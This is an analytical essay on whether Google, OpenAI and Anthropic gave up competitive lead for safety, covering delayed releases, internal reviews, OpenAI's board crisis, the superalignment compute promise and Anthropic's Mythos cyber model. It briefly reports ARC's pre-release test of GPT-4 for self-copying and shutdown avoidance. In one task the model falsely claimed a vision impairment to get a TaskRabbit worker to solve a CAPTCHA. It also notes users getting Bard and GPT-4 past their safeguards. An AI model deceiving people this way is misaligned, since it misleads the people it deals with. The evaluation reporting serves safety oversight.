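Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who had started Meena as a side project, and Noam Shazeer, who had helped to develop the transformer, wanted people outside Google to use their chatbot. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, they asked Google to give outside researchers access, to build the chatbot into its voice assistant, and later to offer a public demonstration. Executives repeatedly refused, at least once saying that the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, personally asked the pair to stay but would not promise to release the chatbot, and they left in late 2021 to found a rival company.

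Google also withheld Imagen, a system that generates pictures from written descriptions. According to *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), Google did so because it was concerned about the training data, including the consent of the people in it, and about the social biases the system had inherited from unfiltered web text.

In November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, discussed whether to let people mass-produce AI content without controls. He said he didn't think it would be "responsible for us to be the people driving that" (O'Brien, 2023, *Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*).

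After that, Google's explanations focused more on the risks to Google itself. Jeff Dean, then head of its AI division, told employees in December that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving more conservatively, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2022). He also mentioned accuracy, bias and toxicity. Current and former employees told the Journal that executives had worried about search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue. Microsoft had more to gain from a chatbot that could write because it sells office software, while Google risked putting wrong answers into a search engine that people trusted.

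All these reasons could be sincere, since a chatbot that makes things up misleads its users and embarrasses its owner. But the refusal to give outside researchers access is hard to explain by safety alone. Researchers could have found faults without exposing the public to them, and OpenAI had already given researchers a version of GPT-2 while withholding it from everyone else.

The policy had also begun to loosen before ChatGPT. In August 2022, Google let users try LaMDA in controlled demonstrations (Gizmodo, *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*). According to Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google later fired, the company had also considered a release that May but dropped the idea after his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy internally. Google and almost every AI researcher who commented rejected the sentience claim as baseless, Fortune (2022) reported.

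### Safety work in the same years

The Imagen researchers cited problems with the training data as a reason not to release the system, but wrote that they did "not directly address" those problems in that project.

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) found that a bigger model was better at conversation, but that size alone did much less for safety and accuracy. The researchers therefore had crowdworkers label replies as safe or unsafe, and used the labels to train a filter that removed unsafe replies before the user saw them. To improve accuracy, they taught the model to use outside tools such as a search system. Both methods helped considerably, but LaMDA stayed below human level in both safety and accuracy.

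This safety work seems to have added little to the effort of building the model. The filter needed only a small amount of labelled data, while the initial training of the largest model used 1,024 of Google's specialised chips for almost 58 days. The work was also useful for the product, because few people would want a chatbot that insulted them or invented facts. The LaMDA paper has 60 authors, compared with 11 for the Meena paper, but the list doesn't show who worked on safety and who worked on making the model more capable.

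DeepMind was working on longer-term dangers. *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* describes the two alignment teams the company had by May 2022. The Alignment Team studied how to prevent an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment Team worked on making very capable systems do what people want even when people can't easily tell what that is. One idea was debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

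The Scalable Alignment Team worked closely with the people who trained DeepMind's large language models, and the Alignment Team had recently run a workshop with more than 100 attendees. The hiring post gives no headcount for either team, so it doesn't show how large this effort was compared with DeepMind's capability work. This kind of research also didn't require DeepMind to delay a model.

Google's main safeguard against bad releases was internal review. In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract, Pichai announced AI principles, and the company set up reviewers to apply them. Google's *AI Principles review process* explains that reviewers weighed a project's likely benefits and harms, consulted internal experts and decided whether it should go ahead. If a project might affect several products, a council of senior executives decided. Google told the Washington Post for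 *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* that it had carried out hundreds of these reviews by 2023. The total doesn't show how many projects the reviewers stopped, but Google said that its chatbot had gone through many reviews over the years and that the company had barred wider releases of it.

### Two disputes over oversight

The reviewers worked for Google, and its executives could overrule them. DeepMind's founders had wanted stronger oversight. Before Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that would give an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built, according to an account in the magazine *1843* summarised by 9to5Google. The public did not know who sat on the board.

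DeepMind then spent years negotiating for more independence. Its founders suggested a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they were trying to build. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, describes co-founder Mustafa Suleyman as the most eager to press Google for an ethics and safety board. Google rejected the proposed legal structure, arguing that it made no sense given how much money Google had invested. DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that the talks were over.

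With real independence, DeepMind might have been able to slow down when Google wanted to speed up. But it would still have needed someone to pay for its staff and computers, which would have given Google considerable influence whatever the legal structure. Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reported that, after a reorganisation that year, several engineers feared the separation between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind kept its research autonomy.

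The second dispute concerned Google's ethical AI team. Its co-lead Timnit Gebru had written a paper with colleagues on the risks of large language models, such as the LaMDA system Google was developing. In late 2020 she said that Google had fired her for refusing to retract the paper and then complaining in an email. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. In February 2021 it fired the other co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, saying that she had broken its code of conduct and security policies. AI News (2023) reported that other AI experts left after Gebru did.

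In May 2021, Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics group. A week later, Pichai demonstrated LaMDA at the company's annual conference. Whichever account of the departures is right, Google lost both leaders of a team that studied bias in language models while it was citing fairness as a reason not to release its own language model to the public. Keeping them would have caused Google some embarrassment but reduced its technical lead little, if at all.

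### Code red

*A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 2022) reported on December 21, 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT came out, that Google's management had declared a "code red". The company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, came back for meetings about AI strategy, and Google planned to unveil more than 20 new products in 2023. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of executives that Google listed among its AI review bodies, had already met within two weeks of ChatGPT's release. It reviewed plans for products that Google expected to present at its next conference, according to Deccan Herald's *Google calls in help from Larry Page and Sergey Brin*.

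An internal presentation described Google's "Green Lane" programme, which pushed the employees who checked products for fairness and ethics to approve them faster. Development teams would find ways to conduct their own reviews, and the company would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Google will recalibrate the risk of releasing AI*. Google also compared its tools for identifying hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content with the results OpenAI had published for its own. Google's tools were worse in every category, despite its years of holding models back.

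This led to Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, which Google announced in February 2023 and opened to the public in March. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes how the company's standards changed. Google scored its products' readiness in several categories. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the reviewers that some compromises might be necessary. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but Google might not have time to wait for perfection in other areas.

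Gennai's team later assessed Bard and concluded that it was not ready because it could cause harm. Bloomberg reported that she overruled them. InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a "Pathological Liar"* includes her reply that the decision was not hers alone and that senior leaders from other groups had taken part. Bloomberg's report drew on 18 current and former workers, according to The Verge, and people who talk to reporters may be unhappier than their colleagues. But the presentation, which was management's own plan, supports their account.

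*With the right prompts Google's Bard can easily jump its guardrails* (Prakash, 2023) reports that a nonprofit group got Bard to produce misinformation on eight out of ten topics within weeks of its launch. The testers were trying to make it fail, and nobody knows how much better it would have done after a longer review. Staff on the project had to work at "Bard speed". *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture* (Victor) describes legal reviews that could finish in a day and features that took a week instead of a quarter.

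In April 2023, two years after turning down DeepMind's request for independence, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The merger put DeepMind at the centre of Google's effort to catch up. Hassabis, who became head of the new unit, told Mallaby around the same time, "This is wartime." Pichai wrote that the unit would help to build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly".

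### Whether Google spent its lead

Google arguably gave something up by being cautious. It lost Shazeer and De Freitas, and it let a much smaller company introduce the public to chatbots. Ghahramani explained his reasons for caution before ChatGPT existed, so they weren't an excuse for falling behind. The worry was also reasonable. Microsoft had to restrict its new chatbot in February 2023 after users reported disturbing conversations.

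But the record better fits a company that left its lead unused. Google delayed releases while its researchers kept training larger models. In the two years between the Meena and LaMDA papers, they increased the number of parameters about 50-fold and the training text almost 40-fold. By delaying releases, Google lost some experience with real users and two valuable researchers, but it did little to slow the growth of its models. Google probably gave away more of its lead by publishing the transformer, for reasons unrelated to safety.

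The delay also cost Google little while it lasted, and may even have protected its search business. Once the delay looked likely to cost more, Google changed course within weeks, although its chatbot was no more truthful in December than it had been in November. Google had not lost much by then. It held at least 90% of the search market, ChatGPT had only just passed a million users, and Morgan Stanley's lead analyst on Alphabet was still confident in the company's position. The prospect of a loss was enough to make Google act, much as players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to answer an opponent's risky move with one of their own.

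Google has a defence, which can be inferred from Ghahramani's objection to it being the company that drove mass use of uncontrolled AI. Once OpenAI had put a chatbot in front of millions of people, Google protected the public much less by holding back, so even a careful company might have released one. That could justify launching Bard, but not launching it over the objections of the people who had assessed it or pressing reviewers to hurry.

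Google probably had time for a few more months of review. In December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" of his own at OpenAI because of Google's Gemini models (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*). Google's executives could not have known in 2022 that they would recover so well. But they had more money and more users than any rival, and they still decided they couldn't wait.

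## OpenAI from GPT-2 to the end of its clear lead, 2019 to 2024

OpenAI was known in 2019 for withholding its language model GPT-2, almost four years before ChatGPT prompted Google's code red. It was then a small laboratory with far less money than Google, but by March 2023 it had the strongest language model on the market. Its record shows how one company treated safety before and after it gained a clear lead.

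### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. The company had trained four sizes and released them one at a time: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

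*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that during the nine months, OpenAI staff monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no sign that anyone had done it, and the talk had declined by mid-May. They could not rule out misuse by states, which is much harder to observe.

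OpenAI also formed partnerships with four outside institutions. Researchers at Cornell University studied how easily disinformation written by a language model fools people, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists could use GPT-2. A team at the University of Oregon studied the model's biases, and one at the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect its output.

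OpenAI chose this delay and used it for safety work, but it gave up little by waiting. It had no product that depended on GPT-2 and could keep training larger models in the meantime. Its lead was also slight. Students in Munich and at Brown University independently replicated GPT-2, and the Brown group published its version. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that withholding a model would not stop motivated people from reproducing it.

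OpenAI's example may have influenced others. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released a similar model, GROVER, in stages, and the company Hugging Face kept some of its language models private. This looks like an early case of Amodei's race to the top, but the source is OpenAI's own report, and these organisations might have been careful anyway.

OpenAI decided who could study the larger versions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that outside auditors in a staged release may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board, rather than the developer, choose the auditors.

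### GPT-3 and the departures to Anthropic

In May 2020, six months after releasing the full GPT-2, OpenAI described GPT-3. It had more than 100 times as many parameters, so there is no sign that OpenAI's caution over releases had slowed its training of bigger models.

OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers, where developers could send it text and get replies, rather than releasing the model for download. This let the company watch for abuse and cut off offenders. It also let OpenAI charge for use and made the model harder to copy. The arrangement was sensible, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI would give anything up for safety.

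The push for larger models came partly from people who worked on safety. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former OpenAI researcher, says Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued for scaling up to GPT-2 and GPT-3 because he thought alignment research needed a model that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. As the former researcher understands it, Amodei also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano opposed the strategy internally. Amodei later argued against a 2023 pause on the same grounds, that researchers need capable models to study.

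Amodei also fought for the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer project that was closer to AGI. According to Tech Brew, which summarised his notes from the period, this was his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a project. If the notes are right, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to keep one of its best-known safety promises, and Microsoft stood to lose if OpenAI kept it.

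Amodei and several colleagues left in 2020 and founded Anthropic the next year. Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, both among the first four authors listed on the GPT-2 report, also went to Anthropic. OpenAI lost some of its most experienced safety staff and gained a competitor, which made its later lead shorter than it might have been.

### Seven months with GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. Scores in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) suggest a large lead. GPT-4 got 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, compared with 70.7% for the best language model from another developer. On a set of programming problems, GPT-4 got 67%, compared with 26% for the best model from another developer. The comparison left out rivals' unreleased models.

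In the system card, the part of the report about risks, OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before the launch, partly because it worried that a race would lower safety standards and speed up AI development.

From August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risk to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4. Those who studied weapons found that the model could shorten some research by several hours compared with a search engine, though its answers were often vague or wrong. One tester connected it to chemical databases and a supplier's catalogue, and it found compounds for sale that were similar to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI acknowledged that someone could use the same steps to find alternatives to dangerous compounds.

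The company used the experts' findings to train the model further. As part of this, it gave a copy of GPT-4 a written rubric and had it classify the model's replies, for example as a proper refusal, an evasive one, a harmful answer or a safe one. The training then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for prohibited content. Users could still get around the safeguards with carefully written prompts.

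The most important outside test, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), was much more limited. ARC, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In one task, the model claimed to have a vision impairment to get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA for it. Overall, ARC found the model ineffective at surviving and spreading on its own.

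But ARC never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. It also couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further) for these tasks. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to do its own fine-tuning and test the final version before anyone could reliably judge the risk, but released GPT-4 without waiting for either.

Some of the work done in those six months also helped the product, because a model that follows instructions and invents fewer facts is easier to sell. However, OpenAI found that training on human feedback did not significantly change GPT-4's exam scores. That suggests the work mostly improved the model's behavior rather than its capabilities, although the final version also had some new abilities. This delay fits the argument for a careful leader better than anything else OpenAI did between 2019 and 2024.

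OpenAI also had evidence that a longer delay would help. It asked forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions how different launch plans would affect the pace of AI development. They predicted that waiting another six months, and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3, would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI called the method experimental, and it had other things to weigh, such as the benefits to users. Still, it had considered a further delay for safety and decided against it.

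### ChatGPT in the middle of the delay

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3.5 and did more than any other product to start an AI race. At the time, OpenAI was still testing GPT-4, its stronger model, and was delaying its release partly to avoid speeding up such a race.

Google declared its code red three weeks later. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, called the resulting competition a "race to the bottom". In January 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that, in return for a huge new investment, OpenAI would effectively hand control to Microsoft until it had repaid more than the capital. By the time GPT-4 came out, OpenAI had more money to extend its lead but also faced much stronger competition.

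Altman has said he has no regrets. According to a magazine profile, *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, he considers the release a great public service and contrasts it with building the technology behind closed doors. His argument has some merit, since governments and the public paid far more attention to AI once they could use it. But it supports releasing a chatbot at some point, not specifically in November 2022.

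Some alignment researchers defended moving early on more technical grounds. They argued that if developers hold back, easy improvements pile up, and someone may later make them all at once, causing a sudden and dangerous jump. Christiano used this argument to defend work on language models. *What just happened?* replies that work done earlier usually lets people do more work later, and that safety researchers found a reason of this kind for speeding up almost every input to AI progress. Applied that broadly, the argument allows nearly any capability work to count as safety work.

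ChatGPT also came out of research that many people considered alignment work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer, began as a way of making AI do what people want. In one OpenAI experiment, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary GPT-3 model more than 100 times larger. Christiano doubts that the technique mattered much to ChatGPT's success, because he thinks training on examples of good conversations would have had a similar effect. Either way, counting human-feedback research purely as safety work would overstate OpenAI's sacrifice.

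### Bing and the joint safety board

Microsoft also gave the public access to GPT-4 before OpenAI did. The two companies had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release, and Microsoft later listed GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed.

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned as a governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times about an exception (Roose, 2024). He said that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version contained GPT-4. The board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, he said, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

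Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had "mixed in results from an early version" of GPT-4 and that the board had reviewed the test only afterwards. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Madhyamam Online's summary of a New Yorker investigation.

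Willison's *Items tagged bing* links to an early warning, a complaint that a user in India posted on a Microsoft forum on November 23, 2022. The user said Bing's new chat mode had been rude and had called itself "perfect and superior". That conversation may not have involved GPT-4, since Microsoft has confirmed only a small test with mixed results. But the chatbot behaved similarly after Microsoft opened it to a wider public in February 2023.

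GeekWire reported that that wider version also ran on an early GPT-4, for five weeks before OpenAI launched the model itself. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about inaccurate or bizarre answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. The public therefore had access to GPT-4 about six months after its training ended, not seven, and OpenAI's caution could not restrain Microsoft, which had the model and wanted to promote its search engine.

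### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, with GPT-4 well ahead of its competitors, OpenAI made its most specific safety promise. It said it would devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years to learning how to control AI systems much smarter than people, which OpenAI thought might arrive within the decade. It created a superalignment team for this work, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

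The 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company was certain to acquire more, so the 20% would be less than a fifth of its future computing power. If OpenAI used 5% of the July 2023 amount each year for four years while its total computing power doubled annually, superalignment's share would fall from 5% of the total to 2.5% after one year and about 0.6% after three.

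The promise also applied to work on the problem in general, not just the new team's work. OpenAI called the team its chief bet but expected many others to contribute, so it could in principle count their work towards the 20%. Even with these qualifications, it was unusual for a leading developer to attach a number to future safety work, and outsiders could at least ask whether OpenAI had kept its promise.

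### Whether the board could slow the company

OpenAI's nonprofit board had a duty to put humanity's safety before the company's success or even its survival, according to *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, a New Yorker investigation (Farrow and Marantz, 2026). The six-member board could dismiss the chief executive, and it dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023. Sutskever, a board member, had sent other members memos alleging that Altman had misled executives and directors, including about internal safety protocols.

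By the next day, investors were trying to get Altman reinstated, according to briefs in The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*. On November 20, Microsoft's chief executive announced that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other employees would join Microsoft and get whatever resources they needed. Many staff threatened to leave with them. The board gave in to this pressure from investors and employees, as The New York Times' *Ego, Fear and Money* recounts, and Altman was back in less than five days.

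The board legally controlled OpenAI but had little influence over the people who built its models. If those employees had moved to Microsoft, they could have continued the same work with more money and without a nonprofit board overseeing them. Permanently dismissing Altman might therefore have slowed OpenAI without slowing AI development as a whole.

The board never tried to order a delay, so Altman's dismissal did not directly test its power to do so. It dismissed him because it had lost trust in him, and an internal memo attributed the dismissal to a "breakdown in communication". The board also explained its decision poorly and left the public argument to Altman's advisers, who pressed for his return. Staff might have accepted a narrower decision, such as postponing one model by three months for a stated reason.

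After November, though, such a decision was less likely. Sutskever and two other directors who had voted to dismiss Altman lost their seats, and only one of the six original members remained. The two new directors joined after close conversations with Altman. Any director who wanted to delay a model would have known that the last directors to oppose him had lost their seats.

### The end of the superalignment team

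The team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, according to six people familiar with the team's work who spoke to Fortune (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It got a much smaller share of the regular quarterly budget, and managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at one to two percent of the company's computing power, often on the oldest hardware.

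One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI had never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. OpenAI could have meant 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the computing power in the fourth. If it meant the second, it hadn't yet broken its promise, although a team can hardly plan research around computing power it may receive in four years.

Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis. Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI after the crisis, so the team lost the one leader with enough influence to argue for its budget. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. The team published research in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one, but the lack of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

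Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the 20%. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving "to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted to put more emphasis on testing the models OpenAI was building than on theories about controlling much stronger ones. This view of research is defensible and close to the one Amodei had held at OpenAI, but it doesn't explain what happened to the computing power, which the company could have used for testing instead.

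Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left in recent months. When Fortune (2024) reported further departures that August, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI gave up more time than anything else, mainly by delaying GPT-4. Its lead over Google was roughly 18 months by Aschenbrenner's estimate. Stopping all capability work for six months while rivals carried on would have used up a third of that lead, but OpenAI improved GPT-4 and launched ChatGPT during those months. If it made two-thirds of its normal progress, the delay used up about 11% of the lead, and if it made normal progress, none. There is little public evidence that OpenAI postponed training any model for safety between 2019 and 2024.

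The delay probably cost some revenue too, especially after ChatGPT attracted millions of potential customers for a better model. But OpenAI had already gained Microsoft's investment and the world's most popular chatbot before GPT-4 went on sale. OpenAI gave long-term safety work far less computing power than its promise suggested. It also committed some good researchers to that work, but groups of them left in 2020 and again in 2024.

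The timing of these sacrifices does not fit well with the argument for a careful leader. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 for nine months when it had no product to protect, and GPT-4 for about six when it was only starting to become a large business. From 2023 on, with a clear lead and far more money, it did not keep its computing promise. In the spring of 2024 it had little time to test a new model, GPT-4o, as an OpenAI representative later acknowledged in a report carried by the Sun Journal. The company did not become more patient with a longer lead, but it also had more customers, a demanding investor and rivals that ChatGPT had spurred to compete, and any of these could explain the change.

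Much of the evidence for the later years comes from leaks and resignations, which are a biased source because people who lose an argument about safety are more likely to resign and talk to reporters than people who win one. If a manager delayed a model by a month because a safety researcher asked, the public would probably never hear about it. Separate anonymous accounts can also come from the same people. For example, some of those who spoke to Fortune about the superalignment team may also have spoken to the New Yorker.

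Some of the slant also favours OpenAI. Departing employees had to sign agreements not to criticise the company or risk losing their shares, which in Kokotajlo's case were worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares and would drop the clause, but the threat had probably kept some critics quiet. Company denials are no more reliable than critics' accounts. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* treated Microsoft's denial of the India test as a reason to doubt Kokotajlo, but Microsoft then withdrew the denial.

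Leaks are better evidence of what happened than of why. Several sources agree that managers refused the superalignment team's requests for chips, but nobody has published how often they refused the teams working on products. If every team got only a small part of what it asked for, the refusals would reflect a shortage more than a low regard for safety. OpenAI has not released its allocation records for 2023 and 2024, which would settle the matter.

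## Anthropic from the unreleased Claude of 2022 to the summer of 2026

Anthropic, founded by researchers who left OpenAI, trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and did not release it to the public. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at least six months later.

### The Claude that came before ChatGPT

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) attributes the decision to the company's wish not to speed up AI progress. For the same reason, Anthropic generally did not publish its capability research and tried to be careful about showing what its best models could do. It used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it. By March 2023, it had begun to offer Claude to outsiders because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

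The delay lasted about ten months, and Anthropic released Claude only after OpenAI had released its own chatbot. Anthropic's safety research in these years included Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges and corrects its own answers against a written list of principles. Anthropic classed this as alignment research but also gave it as an example of AI speeding up its own development, because it reduces the need for human feedback.

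Anthropic gave no figure for what it lost by delaying Claude's release. At most, it lost the position OpenAI gained from ChatGPT. The loss was probably smaller, since a young company with few computers might have struggled to serve a sudden increase in users. There is no sign that the delay slowed the training of later models.

The delay may have done more for the rest of the world. If Anthropic had released Claude in, say, July 2022, the race that ChatGPT set off might have started four or five months earlier. The delay is therefore one of the better examples of restraint by any developer, although Anthropic, like OpenAI with GPT-2, had no product to protect at the time.

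### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

Some people who dealt with Anthropic in its early years believed this restraint was a policy. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood from Amodei that the company would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. The writer Gwern Branwen came away from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 with the impression that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only second-best ones and wait for somebody else to move first.

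Anthropic published nothing that went that far. Its May 2021 funding announcement, quoted in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*, set the goal of building "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploying them. *Core views* said that safety research should not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

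Anthropic's early releases were consistent with what Moskovitz and Branwen had understood, since the first two generations of Claude were weaker than GPT-4. But in March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier, and later models have regularly done the same. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5, Anthropic's main public release of June 2026, came first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several tests.

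Critics object mainly that Anthropic never announced a change. Investors and employees thought they had joined a company that would avoid racing, and they could not hold it to a policy that existed only in conversation. Some Anthropic employees have answered that the policy was what the company was trying to do at the time, never an explicit commitment. Anthropic could add that holding back Opus in 2024 would have achieved less than holding back Claude in 2022, because Google and OpenAI were already racing by then.

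Amodei now defends being in front. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, he wrote that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier, and that he had learned this lesson repeatedly (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

No one has shown that Anthropic broke a written promise. But two people formed much the same impression, and the company acted in line with it for the first two generations of Claude. It seems most likely that Anthropic had an informal policy and dropped it without saying so, which is a reason to give little weight to its unwritten reassurances.

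### Claude Mythos

In 2026, Anthropic withheld a much more dangerous model. Claude Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them. In early April, the company gave access to about 50 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, according to CyberScoop, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Digital Applied (2026). Under the programme, called Project Glasswing, the partners were to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

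They found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects for security flaws. Reviewers, mostly outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that appeared serious and found that about 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed only 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

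On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months.

By April 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on general release, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had judged it comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities (Willison, 2026). Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, also pointed to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did as well with more guidance from its user.

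Mythos may still have been slightly ahead. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes two simulated attacks on small company networks. A newer version of Mythos completed one in six out of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three. The newer Mythos also completed the other, which no model had done before, in three out of ten attempts. The networks had no active defences, so these results don't show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

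Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos, on June 9, about nine weeks after Project Glasswing began. A week earlier, it had written that it did not have safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It released Fable 5 by accepting less precise safeguards. The model does not answer questions about cybersecurity or sensitive biology and instead passes them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Selected partners got Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards.

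Anthropic still kept the dangerous abilities from the public after the nine weeks ended. That matters because software makers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, and even the earliest of those periods had not ended by June 9.

The government imposed the next delay on June 12, when it barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that the company restored Fable 5 worldwide after the government relaxed the controls, about two weeks later. Anthropic did not choose this delay, so it is not evidence for or against the company's willingness to hold back.

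### What Anthropic did with Mythos in the meantime

Anthropic's own staff used Mythos before and throughout the restriction. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes a March poll of 130 people in the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

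Other figures in the same essay support this. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026, Mythos made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gain depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so real training probably won't speed up nearly as much.

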